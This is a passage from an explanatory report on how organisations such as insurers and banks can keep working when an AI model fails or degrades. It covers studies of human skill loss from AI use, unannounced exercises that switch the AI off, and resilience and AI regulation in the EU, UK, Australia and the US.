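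Scientific American reports a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code. The trial measured what people learned from one task, so it is weak evidence about skills the engineers already had.

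People can also look more capable than they are when they work with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had used AI later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had not used it solved 3.86. The AI users' earlier scores overstated how well they would do alone. Participants chose whether to use AI, so the study does not establish that it made them worse, but managers should still test staff without it before counting on them as a fallback.

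The daily accuracy check could keep the insurer's sorters in practice. Sorting 63 claims without seeing the model's answers takes about five hours, so 30 people taking turns would each do it once every 30 working days. New staff could sort the same claims separately and compare their answers with an experienced colleague's.

### Switching the AI off for practice

In a useful exercise, the organisation switches the AI off without warning, at full load, and for long enough that a backlog forms. If a few volunteers sort 500 claims on a quiet afternoon, that shows they can do the task, but not that the organisation could cope with a real outage.

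People prepare when they know a system will be unavailable. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked ten heavy users in South Korea to work without language models for four days. They often underestimated how long tasks would take. Some postponed work until the study ended, and others accepted lower quality. One said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week. The study was small, but it suggests that an insurer should count postponed and badly done work as well as finished claims.

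An unannounced exercise can also reveal practical problems. The sorters' passwords may have expired, the only manager who knows how to pause the model may be on holiday, or the written instructions may name teams that no longer exist. A few senior managers should know the date so that they can stop the exercise if it starts to harm customers.

An exercise tests the staffing figures only if it uses the full volume of claims. Thirty people could easily sort a trial batch of 1,000 claims, then fall 7,480 behind on the first real day. After two days the backlog would be about 15,000, still within the insurer's limit, but staff would have to find urgent claims among thousands of others. A two-hour exercise would end before this became difficult.

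The insurer can reduce the risk to customers by letting the model sort the same claims in the background, without showing staff its answers. A manager could step in if staff had not reached an urgent claim, and comparing the model's answers with those of staff would help measure the staff's error rate. Releasing the model's answers at the end would test how the receiving teams cope with 15,000 claims arriving at once.

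It is unclear how many organisations rehearse like this. Australia's financial regulator, APRA, warned in April 2026 that resilience practices were not keeping up with AI adoption, according to BCI's *APRA Urges Stronger Oversight as AI Risks Outpace Controls* (2026). BCI, a professional body for continuity planners, says its own research shows organisations moving from frameworks to practical action, but its article gives no figure for how many have practised working without AI.

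An exercise is worthwhile only if the insurer changes its plan afterwards. If sorters turn out to need seven minutes a claim, for example, the insurer will need 167 people instead of 119, or better rules so that people have fewer claims to read.

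## What do regulators and standards require?

British regulators already expect an insurer that uses a language model to sort claims to rehearse working without it, although their resilience rules do not mention language models. Laws and standards written for AI mostly deal with whether a system is accurate, fair and safe, so an insurer could comply with all of them and still have no way to sort claims during an outage.

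### Trustworthy systems and resilient services

Shelby argues that the rules affecting AI follow two separate approaches, which the table below summarises.

| | Rules for trustworthy AI | Rules for resilient services |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | The model or AI system | The service that customers rely on |
| What counts as failure | Harm, bias, opacity or a prohibited use | Intolerable disruption, or failure to recover |
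| How they treat suppliers | As sources of documents and evidence of compliance | As dependencies that may be hard to replace |
| Main examples | The EU AI Act and NIST's AI framework | The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and the UK's operational resilience rules |

Different departments usually handle the two sets of rules. Shelby writes that model-risk and data-science teams handle trustworthiness, operations teams handle resilience, and they rarely share a register. The insurer's data scientists could therefore approve the sorter even if nobody has asked how long the insurer could manage without it.

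Separate international standards cover business continuity and AI management. An organisation that adopts ISO 22301, the continuity standard, analyses the effects of disruption, sets recovery priorities, and writes and exercises plans. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard published in 2023, covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and regular review. Auditors can certify an organisation against either standard, but a certificate shows that it has a management process, not that its model is accurate. Neither standard sets a maximum error rate or recovery time.

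Any organisation can adopt these standards, but its legal duties depend on its sector. Finance has the most developed resilience rules. Outside finance, the EU's revised Network and Information Security Directive (NIS2) requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to plan for continuity and manage supplier risks. A hospital that relies on an AI system would have to include it in those plans, but NIS2 does not require the hospital to set an impact tolerance for each service. A furniture shop that used the same system to sort complaints might have none of these duties.

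### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other EU financial firms since January 2025. It covers their information and communication technology, including any AI system that supports a financial service. If the insurer operated in the EU, it would have to record its contract with the model's provider in a register, test the systems behind its critical functions every year, and report major incidents. It would also need a plan for leaving the provider and a contract that gave it rights of access and audit.

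Silent degradation does not fit easily into the reporting rules. A firm must send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. In the case of the insurer's 21-day fault, neither deadline would have started until somebody noticed the misrouted claims.

The reports are still useful to a planner. Tuominen (2026), in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks*, writes that "IT change" was the root cause of 38% of the major incidents banks reported in 2025. Most of Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026 also began with changes, and an insurer that rents a model may not know when its provider has changed it.

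Some large banks must also hire "ethical hackers" to attack their live systems at least once every three years. Tuominen, who sits on the European Central Bank's supervisory board, reports that more than 80 banking groups have received notice of these tests. A bank that changed its model twice a year would go through about six versions between tests, so it could not rely on the tests alone to find weaknesses such as prompt injection.

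Firms have not fully met even the conventional parts of DORA. Tuominen reports that some banks are behind in renegotiating supplier contracts and in continuity planning. In the same magazine, Santa Purgaile of the Bank of Latvia reports that many firms, especially outside banking, struggled to build supplier registers and map their dependencies. A model hidden inside a supplier's product would be even harder to find.

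### The UK's operational resilience rules

British financial firms have to identify their important business services, set an impact tolerance for each, and map the people, technology and suppliers each one depends on. They must also be able to stay within these tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. This last duty took full effect in March 2025. According to Shelby, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has confirmed that the rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

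For the insurer, paying claims would be an important business service. Losing the AI model that sorts claims for 19 days is a plausible scenario because customers lost Claude Fable 5 for that long in June 2026. The thirty remaining human sorters could not keep the backlog within the insurer's limit of 20,000 claims, so the insurer would have to prepare a second model, write sorting rules, or train more people. A senior manager would be accountable for that choice.

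The rules require a firm to express its impact tolerance as a length of time, but the firm may add other measures. Shelby wants firms to add a measure of correctness. The insurer's limit of 1,000 extra misrouted claims would be one, and it would not require a change in the law.

### Has any AI developer come under direct supervision?

Both the EU and the UK can designate suppliers that many financial firms depend on, and regulators can then examine those suppliers directly. By early December 2026, neither had designated a company that specialises in developing AI models.

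The EU's three financial supervisory authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers in November 2025. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they began with the registers in which firms record their technology contracts. The 19 suppliers on the list include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

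Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps lead the oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. The officials gave no timetable.

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers count as "critical third parties". The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, were companies in the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* describes designation as a rolling process, in which the Treasury can add suppliers that meet the criteria. Wraight (2026) reports in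 *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which appear on these lists, sell access to AI models through their clouds, and Google also develops Gemini. But British oversight covers only the services that regulators consider systemic, so Google Cloud's designation does not show that regulators are examining Gemini.

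Direct supervision could reduce opacity of access and supply, but not opacity of mechanism. EU overseers can demand information, carry out inspections, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose penalties. They could ask two AI developers which data centres and cloud companies they both use, which no single insurer can find out for itself. Under both regimes, financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers, so the insurer would still need a fallback.

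### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies across all sectors and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions must state how accurate the systems are. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and be protected against attacks such as data poisoning.

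Article 15 therefore overlaps with the resilience rules. It mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but it sets no general error rate, and a backup inside the system would not help a customer that lost access to the whole system.

The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the old and new dates:

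| High-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as credit scoring and employment screening | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products regulated under other EU laws, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The insurer's sorter would probably not count as high-risk under the Act. Annex III covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but does not mention routing home and motor claims. The Act classifies a system by the danger it poses to people's health, safety and rights, whereas a continuity planner also cares about how much the organisation depends on it.

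A firm that builds on a rented model could find it difficult to comply with Article 15. The Act treats whoever develops a system and puts it into use under their own name as its provider, so a bank that built a credit-scoring system on a rented language model would have to show that the system was accurate and robust without being able to inspect the model's weights. Since August 2025, the Act has given such firms some help by requiring developers of new general-purpose models to tell them about the models' capabilities and limitations.

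### What APRA found in Australia

A review by APRA, Australia's financial regulator, gives some evidence of how well firms are prepared, which rules do not show. In late 2025 APRA examined a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees, and it reported its findings in a letter to the industry on 30 April 2026 (APRA, 2026). All the firms were adopting AI, and the uses they were testing or introducing included claims triage, which is close to what the insurer's sorter does.

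Some firms relied heavily on one provider for several uses, and few had tested how they would leave or replace a critical AI provider. Contracts seldom had specific terms on audit rights, model updates or incident notification. Boards relied too much on suppliers' presentations and did not look closely enough at unpredictable model behaviour or the effect on critical operations.

APRA also found that when AI was built into other software, firms often could not see which underlying model, training data or subcontractors it depended on. This limited their ability to independently assess the system's performance and resilience. Better contracts could reduce these problems of access and supply.

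The letter also criticises many firms for relying on "point in time and sample based" checks, which APRA considers poorly suited to models that "learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few firms had continuous monitoring that could detect drift or other faults promptly.

That criticism needs some qualification, because a rented language model usually has fixed weights and does not learn from each claim. Its accuracy can still fall if the claims change or the provider replaces the model. The problem is checking only once rather than sampling, since the insurer's daily check of 63 claims is also a sample.

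In its letter, APRA expects firms to map their whole AI supply chain, have credible fallbacks for critical operations, and monitor models continuously, with more effort for more critical uses. The letter gives no sample sizes or alarm levels, and practitioners told NIST that they lacked such thresholds.

APRA did not say how many firms it examined or give percentages, so "few" could mean almost none or a sizeable minority. It also chose the firms instead of sampling them at random. But a regulator can question firms more closely than researchers running a voluntary survey can. These were also large firms with more resources than most, so smaller ones are unlikely to be much better prepared.

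APRA and the markets regulator ASIC then held nine discussions with more than 380 organisations and summarised them in *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026). The discussions were mostly about AI-assisted cyberattacks, but participants also discussed the danger of many firms depending on the same AI provider. The regulators suggested that boards ask what would happen if a common provider failed. They also advised that if a firm would be debating a key decision for the first time during an incident, it should treat that as a priority gap.

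### The American guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, and banks remain responsible for deciding how to control the systems it leaves out.

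This boundary is odd because a bank could move to a more opaque model and receive less specific advice about it. Suppose the bank screens payments with a conventional machine-learning model that estimates the probability of fraud. The guidance covers that model. If the bank replaced it with a language model and kept a set of written rules as a fallback, the guidance would cover neither, because it excludes both language models and simple rule-based software.

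SR 26-2 is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Reviewers traditionally check whether the theory behind a model makes sense, but a learned model may have no such theory. So for some models, the agencies accept that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models "may be more practical", though neither is conclusive on its own. The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes. Banks should do this for models they buy as well, even when the vendor will not disclose the code or data.

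The OCC and the other two agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. The OCC's April bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says the request will come "in the near future".

### General rules or rules for AI?

Shelby reports that the FCA prefers technology-neutral rules because it thinks detailed rules are unsuitable for a technology that changes within months. The American agencies gave almost the same reason for excluding generative AI from SR 26-2, but Britain's general rules still apply to language models. Rapid change is therefore a better argument for flexible rules than for having none.

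General rules also have the advantage of already being in force. DORA and the British regime applied throughout 2026, while the EU postponed its high-risk AI duties by 12 to 16 months. General rules also protect a service whether a language model or a simple program does the work. They may soon be tested in Britain, where lawyers expect the FCA to act on AI failings it has found at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

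AI-specific laws can give a firm more regulators and reports to deal with. Carsten Schmitt, Commerzbank's chief financial officer, writes in the same magazine as Tuominen that banks already report incidents under several laws with different definitions, forms and deadlines. The AI Act adds more authorities, with financial regulators responsible for credit assessments and others for uses such as recruitment. Commerzbank would benefit from simpler rules, but staff who have to file several reports on an incident do have less time to fix it.

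The main weakness of general rules is that firms have to work out how to apply them. APRA, whose own rules are technology-neutral, found that firms tended to treat AI as "just another technology" and overlooked how models behave differently. A firm used to planning for outages may set a limit on downtime without thinking to set one on wrong answers. AI-specific laws can also impose duties on model developers, including some that an ordinary insurer could not negotiate in a contract.

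General rules seem adequate when a firm loses a supplier, since it needs a substitute whether the supplier provided a model or a payroll system. Wrong answers from a model require more specific rules, such as an error limit for each critical service and advance notice of model changes. Regulators could add these to existing resilience rules without writing a separate AI law, but they would still have to decide who must monitor a rented model whose version can change without notice. Shelby suggests that the British authorities settle this in the shared-responsibility model they are developing.
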